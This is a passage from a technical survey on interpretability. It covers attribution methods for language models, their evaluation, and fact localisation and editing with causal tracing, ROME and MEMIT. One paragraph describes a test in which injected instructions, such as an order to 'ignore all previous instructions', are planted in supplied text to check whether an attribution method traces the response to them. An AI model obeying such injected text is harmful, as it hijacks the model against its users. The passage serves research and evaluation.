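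Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, show how far this can mislead in long conversations. In one example, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier message in which the agent had combined the customer's health reason with a field in the booking record. Tokengeist scores the inputs to the final claim, then the inputs to each agent message it finds, until it reaches messages from the user or the system. This raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 per cent to 82–94 per cent, depending on the model and dataset. Language models wrote the reference answers and people checked a sample, so the figures measure agreement with annotations, which may differ from what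 caused the claim inside the model. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer creates the same difficulty.

A source can also score high without supporting the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and states something false, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score, because it led to the statement. A tool that looks for supporting evidence might return nothing for that statement. If the model relied instead on what it learned in training, no sentence should score high.

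Even at a single position there is more than one behaviour to explain. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compute the influence of token t as

influence of t = ‖ vᵀ ∂y/∂eₜ ‖

where y is the final vector, from which the model computes its logits, and v is a direction in the space of such vectors. The choice of v sets the behaviour. One choice gives the influence on the logit of a single word, another the influence on the whole distribution over next words, and a third the influence on how sharply the distribution peaks. In one prompt, Llama 3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" traced to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" traced to "the South". An explanation of one word would have missed half of this. When the same family of models translated a difficult line of Dante, many phrasings were about equally likely, so Liu and colleagues explained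 the whole distribution and not one arbitrary word. Their score is a length and can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a token made the behaviour more or less likely.

### Two clues

The formulas' scores differ most clearly when the effect of one token depends on which others are present. Suppose a prompt contains two clues, and m is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In one case the model needs both clues, as with a question that combines facts from two documents. In the other case either clue is enough, as with an article that states the same date twice.

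If the model needs both clues, removing either one takes m from 1 to 0, so each has an occlusion score of 1. The Shapley value averages each clue's effect over the two orders in which the clues can be restored. The first clue restored changes nothing, and the second raises m from 0 to 1. Each clue comes second in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

If either clue is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so both occlusion scores are 0. In the Shapley calculation, the clue restored first now raises m to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again averages 0.5.

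The gradient methods need a value of m for partial amounts a and b of the two clues. The simplest formulas are ab when the model needs both and a + b − ab when either is enough. They give:

| | Occlusion | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Occlusion of both as one span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model needs both clues | 1 each | 1 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1 |
| Either clue is enough | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1 |

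Occlusion distinguishes the two cases, but its scores add up to 2 in one and 0 in the other, although the clues together change m by 1. A reader who sees two zeros could conclude that the date in the article had no effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to 1, but they give the two cases identical scores even though the cases are opposites. Merging the clues into one span also gives identical scores, and it hides that there were two clues.

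A linear surrogate has the same limitation. Fitted by least squares to m itself in the four possible runs, it gives each clue a weight of 0.5 in both cases, and its prediction is off by 0.25 in every run. The misfit is a sign that the clues interact. To find out how, a researcher can combine the four runs:

m(both) − m(first only) − m(second only) + m(neither)

The result is 1 when the model needs both clues and −1 when either is enough. No pair of scores contains this information, but computing the result takes only three runs beyond the original.

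### Words or sentences

The two-clue example suggests a tradeoff in unit size: small units can split evidence that works together, while large ones can hide how it works. To test the effect of unit size, Tang and colleagues divided conversations into either words or sentences, scored the units with Llama-3.1-8B, and checked how well the scores identified the right earlier messages. The test covered 62 statements from ten conversations in one dataset and 60 statements from ten in another.

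Whether words or sentences worked better as units depended on the method. For a method that averages the model's attention over all layers, using sentences instead of words raised the F1 of the recovered links between messages by 0.16 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. F1 is an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missing and false links. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the large shares of attention that punctuation and other uninformative tokens often receive. One such token can dominate the score of a word-sized unit but has less effect on a whole sentence. AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the text and measures the attention each time, did better with words. On one dataset, they raised the share of original sources it found by 0.28. But its running time grew with the number of units, which made words impractical for large tests.

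The result shows that a unit size that suits one method can harm another, so a comparison that gives every method the same units may favour some of them. It doesn't show which unit best identifies an individual word, because the sample was small and the outcome measured was the right message.

Tang and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these conversations, which had a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs for each statement. In a single pass it found only about 41 per cent of the original sources, whereas a simple measure of text similarity found about 59 per cent. They suspect the cause is the sparsity penalty, which leaves only a few sentences with nonzero scores. ContextCite worked with even fewer runs per sentence in the Antarctica example, so the low number of runs per sentence can't alone explain the poor result. The assumption of a few independent sources may fit less well when one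 message in a conversation restates another.

### Deleting or keeping the top tokens

Researchers most often test a set of scores by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the behaviour weakens, or by keeping only those tokens and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues made both tests standard for text in 2020 with a benchmark called ERASER. They called the drop after deletion *comprehensiveness*, which should be large, and the drop after keeping only the top tokens *sufficiency*, which should be small.

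Both tests can mislead when the input contains two clues. If either clue is enough on its own, deleting only the top token doesn't change m, even when the method has correctly ranked the two clues first and second. If the model needs both, m isn't preserved when only the top token is kept. Researchers therefore repeat the tests with different numbers of tokens deleted or kept. Deleting only one token also favours occlusion unfairly, because occlusion ranks tokens by how much m falls when each is deleted, and no other method can beat it on that test.

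Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the top one, three and five sources. They also tested all the scores together by deleting random sets of sources, adding up the scores of those that remained, and checking whether the sums ranked the sets in the same order as the actual probabilities of the response. On three datasets and two models in 2024, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat occlusion, attention, a gradient method and text similarity. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. ContextCite's success at predicting the effects of random deletions is less surprising, since it fits its weights to random deletions.

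In 2026, Liu and colleagues applied the deletion test to six models with one to four billion parameters. They replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token, over 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. One dataset, LAMBADA, contains passages whose last word depends on clues spread across earlier sentences, and the other contains German-to-English translations. For the smallest Llama model on LAMBADA, the average fall was 0.26 for random tokens, 1.19 for integrated gradients, 1.28 for gradient × input and 1.32 for the two best new methods.

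All of these methods beat chance by much more than they differ from one another. The best new method significantly beat the best older one in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the ranking changed with the model and dataset. Integrated gradients came last of the real methods on LAMBADA with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, with a fall of 0.69, and first on translation with the largest Gemma model. Surprisingly, the two strongest new methods never use the correct word. They find tokens that affect the whole distribution or its sharpness, and the correct word turned out to depend on those tokens too.

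### Prompts that no longer resemble text

Every deletion test has to replace the deleted tokens with something. The objection from Hase and colleagues, introduced earlier with the MASK token, therefore applies, and the method that makes the prompt strangest may look the best. Replacing tokens with zero vectors clearly has this problem, since no token has a starting vector of zero. Integrated gradients also has it while computing its scores, before any deletion test, because the points on its path generally don't correspond to any text.

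Hooker and colleagues made an early attempt to solve this problem in 2019 by retraining the model. For each method, they removed the pixels it ranked highest from every training image, trained a new model on the result and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. The gaps are no longer unusual to the new model because it was trained on them, but the test no longer measures what the original model relied on. If either of two clues is enough for a correct prediction, the new model can learn to use the one that remains, and the clue the original model relied on will look unimportant. Retraining also takes far too much compute to be practical for a large language model.

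Hase and colleagues proposed changing the training once, by including inputs with missing tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied this idea at a much larger scale in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to fill in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, so the model learns to respond to positions with no information. A researcher can then remove a token by masking it, which produces the kind of input the model was trained on. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

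This answers much of the objection for Steerling-8B but doesn't help with models trained in the usual way. Even for Steerling-8B, the masked inputs may still be somewhat unusual, because training masks positions at random, whereas a deletion test masks the most informative ones. Random masking would rarely remove every name from a passage and leave every other word.

For ordinary models, researchers usually address this problem by replacing tokens with other plausible tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models*, had a second language model write fluent replacements for the tokens that a method ranked highest. If the replacement produces "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "Seattle" becomes unlikely, and unusual input can't be the reason because the sentence is normal.

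Replacing the name with "Eiffel Tower" removes the evidence for Seattle and adds evidence for Paris, and both changes lower the probability of "Seattle". The test therefore compares two landmarks and can't show what the model would do without any landmark. Repeating it with several other landmarks at least shows how much the result depends on the substitute.

### Equal amounts of input

A deletion test can also favour a method for a reason unrelated to the order of its scores. Some tests avoid a sharp line between top tokens and the rest by keeping each token with a probability equal to its score. Zhao and Shan used such a test in 2024. If D is the distance between the model's output distributions for the original and the thinned prompt, and D₀ is the distance when every token is gone, then

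retention score = (D₀ − D) / D₀

with negative results counted as zero. A method does well if the tokens that tend to survive are enough to produce nearly the original output.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well by giving high scores to everything. They ran the original test on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

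| Method | Words kept on average | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table, because they left the model with four times as many words or more.

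Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the scores average a set value π. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which keep two tokens on average. A second method gives the same tokens the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which keep only 1.2 on average. The two methods rank the tokens identically and differ only in how many they keep. For any π, the correction turns both sets into the same four numbers, so the methods get the same result.

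Huang and Chan repeated the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, on five datasets and with two models. Random scores now had the lowest retention averages for both models, 0.427 and 0.365, compared with 0.505 and 0.467 for the best methods. In the corresponding test, which removes high-scoring tokens, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average on that test for both models, but no method was clearly best on retention. Most of the advantage over random scores appeared when more than half of the prompt's words remained.

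Huang and Chan give two possible reasons for this last result. The model may need many words of context before any of them are useful, or the methods may put the most important words in the wrong order. The results of Liu and colleagues count somewhat against the second reason, since deleting just 5 to 20 per cent of the tokens did several times as much damage as random deletion. Their test deletes the same number of tokens for every method, so it doesn't have the bias that Huang and Chan found. But the tasks also differed, since readers can't guess the last word of a LAMBADA passage without particular clues, whereas a film review usually expresses its opinion in many places. Deleting equal numbers of tokens also doesn't answer the earlier objection, because the test still replaces tokens with zero vectors.

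### Planted shortcuts

None of these tests compares the scores with a known right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) created one in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding artificial tokens to a classifier's training texts so that the tokens predicted the label, for example by inserting one token into positive reviews and another into negative ones. They confirmed that the trained model relied on these tokens, then checked whether each attribution method ranked them at the top. They also planted shortcuts that depended on a second token or on the order of a pair, which are similar to the case where the model needs both clues.

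Some of the most popular methods, in common configurations, did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. Results also varied with the model and dataset, so Bastings and colleagues recommended repeating the test for each new combination instead of looking for one best method. They used BERT and an older recurrent model, both far smaller than current language models.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a similar check without retraining anything. They inserted malicious instructions into the supplied text, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. ContextCite ranked the inserted text as the most influential source for the model's response in more than 95 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the method finds a single dominant cause, but the test doesn't measure how well it handles several weaker causes, which ordinary answers may have.

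### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. An explanation of what the model learned should change a great deal when those weights are replaced. Plain gradients passed this test, but the highlighted images from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same even with random weights in the upper layers.

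A method that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing proves little. A method that used the model's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its scores would change completely whenever the weights changed.

Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that failing a sanity check can also be ambiguous, because the outcome depends on the task. Suppose every image shows one bright object on a black background. Gradient × input gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the object's outline can remain after the weights are randomised, and the maps then look similar partly because of the images. In experiments on simple tasks they designed, Yona and Greenfeld found that some of the earlier conclusions may have reflected the choice of task more than a defect in the methods. Sarpong and Commey therefore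 treat such results as evidence about one implementation on one architecture and dataset, and keep them separate from the mathematical properties of a method. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders similarly use random models as a control.

### What scores cannot determine

A method could do well on all these tests and its scores could still fail to answer a question about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a group of methods that includes integrated gradients and Shapley values. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

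- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the output at the reference (or its average over several references).
- The method is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The models that might have produced the scores include functions that can bend several times, as neural networks can.

The theorem limits how well the scores can answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour close to the actual input, such as whether the output rises when one input increases slightly. For any rule that answers the question from the scores, the share of "yes" cases it is guaranteed to get right and the share of "no" cases it is guaranteed to get right add up to at most 100 per cent. A coin flip reaches that total with 50 and 50, and always answering "yes" reaches it with 100 and 0.

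An example with a single input shows why. The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² both output 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g. The score depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints, which don't determine how the model behaves near x = 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

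The theorem limits what a method can guarantee across all the models the theorem covers. For a particular language model, the scores may well be informative, as the deletion tests suggest, but a user can't tell this from the scores alone. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion or plain gradients, because they aren't complete. The gradients of f and g at x = 1 are 1 and −2, which answers this question immediately. Both methods can fail in other ways, as the levelled-off output and the repeated date showed.

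Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. At x = 1.1, f gives 1.1 and g gives 0.77, so one more run distinguishes them. In the Space Needle example, testing 50 named landmarks takes 50 runs and gives an exact answer for those landmarks in that prompt. A question about landmarks in general requires a random sample, which gives an answer with a margin of error. Neither answer depends on completeness, a path or a sparsity penalty.

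Direct queries require many runs when nobody knows which ones to make. The 98 sentences about Antarctica form 4,753 pairs, and in any of those pairs, either sentence alone could be enough. Scores guarantee nothing, but they can narrow the search. Once ContextCite has picked out two sentences, three more runs (without the first, without the second and without both) show whether the model needed them both.

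## Locating and editing a fact in MLP weights, and judging the result

Replacing "Space Needle" with another name shows that the model's answer, "Seattle", depends on the landmark's name. But Seattle isn't in the prompt, so the link between the two must come from the weights. Meng and colleagues searched for this link using *causal tracing*, then rewrote it using *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that, for example, the model says the Space Needle is in Paris.

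A successful edit invites three different claims:

- The edit works: asked where the Space Needle is, the model now answers "Paris".
- The fact was stored there: the edited weights are where the model kept the link to Seattle.
- The model's knowledge changed: the model also answers correctly when a question merely depends on the new location, such as which country the Space Needle is in.

Evidence for one of these claims can easily pass for evidence for another.

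### Causal tracing on the Space Needle prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of one model on the same prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for GPT-J on the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the *clean run*, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every activation. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
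2. In the *corrupted run*, the researcher adds noise to the four tokens of the name, as in the earlier experiment on GPT-2 XL. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the *restored run*, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one activation, at a chosen position and layer, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect of the restored activation is

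tracing effect = p("Seattle", restored run) − p("Seattle", corrupted run)

The noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" by 0.922. If one restoration raised it to 0.462, the restoration's effect would be 0.461, or half of what the noise removed. Repeating the third run for each of the nine positions at each of the 28 layers takes 252 runs and maps where restoring a clean activation helps. Unlike an ablation, which tests whether the model needs a unit, this procedure tests whether restoring the unit is enough to repair a damaged run.

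Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single residual-stream vector had a large effect at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there. It also had a large effect at the last token of the subject ("le" in the Space Needle prompt) in the middle layers, where the average gain in probability peaked at 8.7 percentage points.

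To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this produced gains of up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. The Space Needle map for GPT-J also uses blocks of ten MLPs, so it can't show which MLP in a block mattered.

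In a further test, they restored a residual-stream vector but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. This suggests that the MLPs in between process the name in a way the prediction depends on. The pattern is an average, though. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

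Causal tracing shows that an activation at "le" carries something from which later layers can produce "Seattle", but it doesn't show which weights put it there, because all three runs use the same weights. An MLP's output depends on its own matrices and on everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream, so a restored MLP output could carry information that an earlier layer retrieved. Concluding that a particular matrix stores the fact takes a further inference, which Meng and colleagues tried to support by changing the matrix.

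### ROME's update

ROME treats an MLP's down-projection matrix, W (written D earlier), as a memory that maps an input *key*, k, to an output *value*, v = Wk. In GPT-J, a key has 16,384 entries and a value has 4,096. The key at the token "le" is supposed to identify the Space Needle, and the value is supposed to contain the information the model retrieves about it.

Suppose the memory holds many pairs of keys and values, which form the columns of two matrices K and V. The best W makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible, and it satisfies

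W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

Meng and colleagues assume that training left W at this optimum. To add a new pair (k*, v*), they look for the matrix Ŵ that keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible while returning exactly v* for k*. The standard method for such a problem introduces a vector Λ of multipliers, one for each entry of v*, and leads to

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W removes V. With C = K Kᵀ, what remains is (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

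Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the researcher wants and the value the matrix now returns. C measures how strongly the old keys point in each direction. Researchers estimate C by running the model on Wikipedia text. The formula needs no other information about the facts the model has stored, so researchers can use it even though nobody has a list of them.

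A memory with two-dimensional keys and values shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C = diag(4, 1), as if the key (1, 0) had occurred four times and the key (0, 1) once. The new key-value pair is k* = (1, 1) and v* = (3, 1).

- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and its product with k* is 1.25.
- The gap v* − Wk* is (2, 0), so Λ = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0).
- The update Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]].
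- The new matrix is Ŵ = [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]], which returns (3, 1) for (1, 1), as required.

The update moves the common key's value from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0), a change of 0.4, and the rare key's value from (0, 1) to (1.6, 1), a change of 1.6. Over the five old occurrences, the total squared change is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. An update that ignored how common the keys are would add [[1, 1], [0, 0]] to the weights and store the new pair equally well, but it would move both values by 1, for a total squared change of 5.

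The formula protects keys less when they resemble k*. For the key (1, 0.9), the value moves by 0.4 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.84, compared with 2 for k* itself. If the model represents two landmarks with similar keys, editing one will tend to affect the other.

### Choosing the key and the value

In a real edit, k* has to work in more than one context, so Meng and colleagues put each of 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, record the key at the name's last token, and average the keys.

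With the weights fixed, gradient descent optimises the value v* to make "Paris" likely when v* replaces the MLP's output at "le". A second loss term penalises changes to the predictions for "The Space Needle is a", so that the model continues to classify the landmark as the same kind of thing.

The search for v* can return any vector that later layers turn into "Paris", and doesn't read it from a place where the model keeps facts about Paris. A successful edit therefore shows only that those layers respond to such a vector at "le". The model could still have stored the old link to Seattle elsewhere.

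### MEMIT's spread over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, edits six neighbouring MLPs in GPT-J, which they number 3 to 8, counting the lowest layer as 0. It works as follows:

1. For each fact, a search finds a residual-stream vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the vector h at the subject's last token after layer 8. The difference z − h is the change that the six MLPs have to produce together.
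2. The method assigns layer 3 one sixth of this change for every fact and updates the layer's down-projection matrix.
3. It runs the model again, because the edit has altered what the higher layers receive, and measures how much of each change is still missing.
4. It assigns layer 4 one fifth of what is missing, layer 5 one quarter, and so on, until layer 8 receives all of the rest.

Each edited layer l receives (z − h) / (L − l + 1), where L is the last edited layer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes the shrinking denominator as dividing the change equally over the remaining layers. If every layer delivered its share exactly, each would contribute one sixth of the original difference.

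Within a layer, the update for the whole batch is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between the desired and current outputs. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force the matrix to return the new values exactly, which lets it disturb the old facts less. With the numbers from the small example and C₀ = diag(4, 1), the matrix returns (2.11, 1) for k* instead of (3, 1).

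Neither method explains any individual weight. In ROME, the change to the weight in row i and column j is the i-th entry of Λ times the j-th entry of C⁻¹k*. For GPT-J, 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers therefore determine the changes to all 67 million weights of the matrix. The size of a weight's change doesn't measure its importance to the fact. In the small example, the top left weight rises by 0.4 or by 1, depending on C, although both updates store the same pair. The unit of explanation is the whole matrix in ROME and six matrices in MEMIT. Studying smaller units, such as single weights or learned weight components, requires other methods.

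### Whether the edit works

Researchers commonly test edits on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built for this purpose. The statements are false because a model may already consider a true one likely, which would make the edit too easy. Each comes with paraphrases and prompts about *neighbours*, which are other subjects with the same true answer. For the Space Needle, a neighbour could be Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle. An edit to the Space Needle's location should not change where the model places the market.

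The original scores are success rates. The *rewrite* score, also called efficacy, is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The *paraphrase* score is the same share for reworded prompts. The *neighbourhood* score is the share of neighbour prompts for which the correct answer remains more probable than the new one.

Hase and colleagues use versions that measure the size of the change. If p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards, then

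rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts and averages the results. For a neighbour,

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

where 1 means that the probability of the new answer didn't change. If "Paris" rises from 0.01 to 0.11 for Pike Place Market, the score is 1 − 0.10/0.99 = 0.90.

The two versions can disagree. If an edit left "Paris" with a probability of 0.02 and "Seattle" with 0.01, it would count as a full success under the original definition but have a rewrite score of at most 0.02 under the other. Both neighbourhood scores consider only Seattle and Paris, so neither would necessarily fall if an edit made the model place Pike Place Market in Portland.

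On the original scores, the methods look very good. The table gives percentages for GPT-J from the ROME and MEMIT papers:

| Method | Facts edited | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 1 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
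| MEMIT, all facts together | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Fine-tuning shows why the neighbourhood score is necessary. The fine-tuned model learned the new answer but also gave it for most neighbours. ROME largely avoided this when editing a single fact, but after 10,000 consecutive edits its scores were at chance level.

These scores compare the probabilities of given answers, but users read what the model writes. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered incorrectly, edited the correct answers into the model one at a time, and let the edited model respond freely. A second language model judged the responses. Across six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual tests. ROME reached 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2 per cent.

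The researchers traced most of the difference to two practices in the usual tests. The first is *teacher forcing*. When an answer has several tokens, such as "Horacio Coppola", the test supplies the correct earlier tokens before it checks the next one, so an early mistake doesn't affect the later ones. The second is cutting off the response at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have written next isn't scored. For ROME on Llama-3-8b, with no instructions in the prompt, accuracy was 95.4 per cent when the test cut off the response and 47.8 per cent when the model stopped by itself.

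Some of the failures have little to do with the edited fact. One edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating the name. Another, asked about the end of April Fools' Day, began with the intended "April 1st" but then contradicted it with "ends at noon on April 2nd". The lower figure therefore measures whether edited models are useful for answering questions, and it probably understates how often an edit installs the intended association.

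The form of the prompt can affect whether an edit appears to work. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts using questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" After successful edits, the models still failed about 70 per cent of the time to correctly complete statements such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". An explanation that relies on an edit should therefore specify the prompts used and whether the model had to write the answer itself.

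### Whether the fact was stored there

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that middle MLPs store facts. They tried the edit at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and found that it generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found its largest effects. But both results were averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and a fact is easiest to change there, tracing should also find the best place to edit each individual fact.

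Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers and recorded the rewrite score. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

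They also calculated how much of the variance in the rewrite scores different quantities could account for:

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. A researcher choosing a layer to edit would do better to use one that works well on average than to trace the particular fact.

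ROME's high success rate makes this result harder to interpret. Its average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. Scores therefore vary little between facts, which leaves little for tracing to predict, and much of the variance is presumably between the last layer and the others. But the finding also held for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, for GPT-2 XL, and for a second dataset. With other editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained less of the variance (58.5 per cent on average), yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

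The other goals included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and *fact forcing*, which is Hase and colleagues' term for making the model produce the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies its set-up but has little practical use. It helped less with erasure, even though erasing a fact seems to require knowing where it is.

In their reading, causal tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough addition at one layer may override what the others contribute. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit can succeed at a layer that never stored the fact. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any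 middle MLP could store any fact equally well, which weakens a successful edit as evidence of where the fact was stored.

Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing. It drew attention to the MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They add that this comparison, too, rests on averages, and that a test on individual facts would be stronger evidence. Causal tracing still supports the claim that, in a typical prompt, the middle-layer activations at that token carry information that the answer depends on.

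A later experiment suggests that edits often leave the old fact in place. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo ROME edits without knowing which fact had changed or having the original matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. ROME's update is a large rank-one matrix, so it should be among the first terms. In GPT-2 XL, the largest term had almost the same direction as the update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1.

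The researchers removed the largest terms and checked whether the model returned to its original prediction. With the best number of terms removed, it did so for about 94 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80 per cent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 per cent in Qwen2.5. The edit therefore seems to override the old association without erasing it. The experiment can't show whether the old answer comes from what is left of the edited matrix or from other layers, which ROME leaves unchanged. Either way, a successful edit doesn't show that the researcher found and replaced the model's record of the fact.

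### Whether the model's knowledge changed

A person who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would also conclude that it was in France and that a visitor to Seattle couldn't see it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences *ripple effects*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits with questions that test six things. The table uses their example of an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

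| What the test covers | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Composition with facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition with facts about another subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Other names for the subject | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
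| Preservation of other answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the six criteria, although larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Two papers differ on which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and worse still as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) treats logical generalisation as the most difficult category.

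Such failures are unsurprising given how ROME works. The search for v* rewards "Paris" as the Space Needle's city, but not "France" as its country. The edit also depends on a key that appears when the model processes the landmark's name. The prompt "The most famous landmark in Seattle is" doesn't contain that name, so the key is absent before the model answers. Meng and colleagues note that the two directions of a fact need separate edits.

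The method that did best on RippleEdits puts the new fact into the prompt, so it intervenes on the input tokens and leaves the weights unchanged. It still left much room for improvement, but the comparison suggests that part of the problem lies in the weight edits rather than in the models' ability to reason from a false premise.

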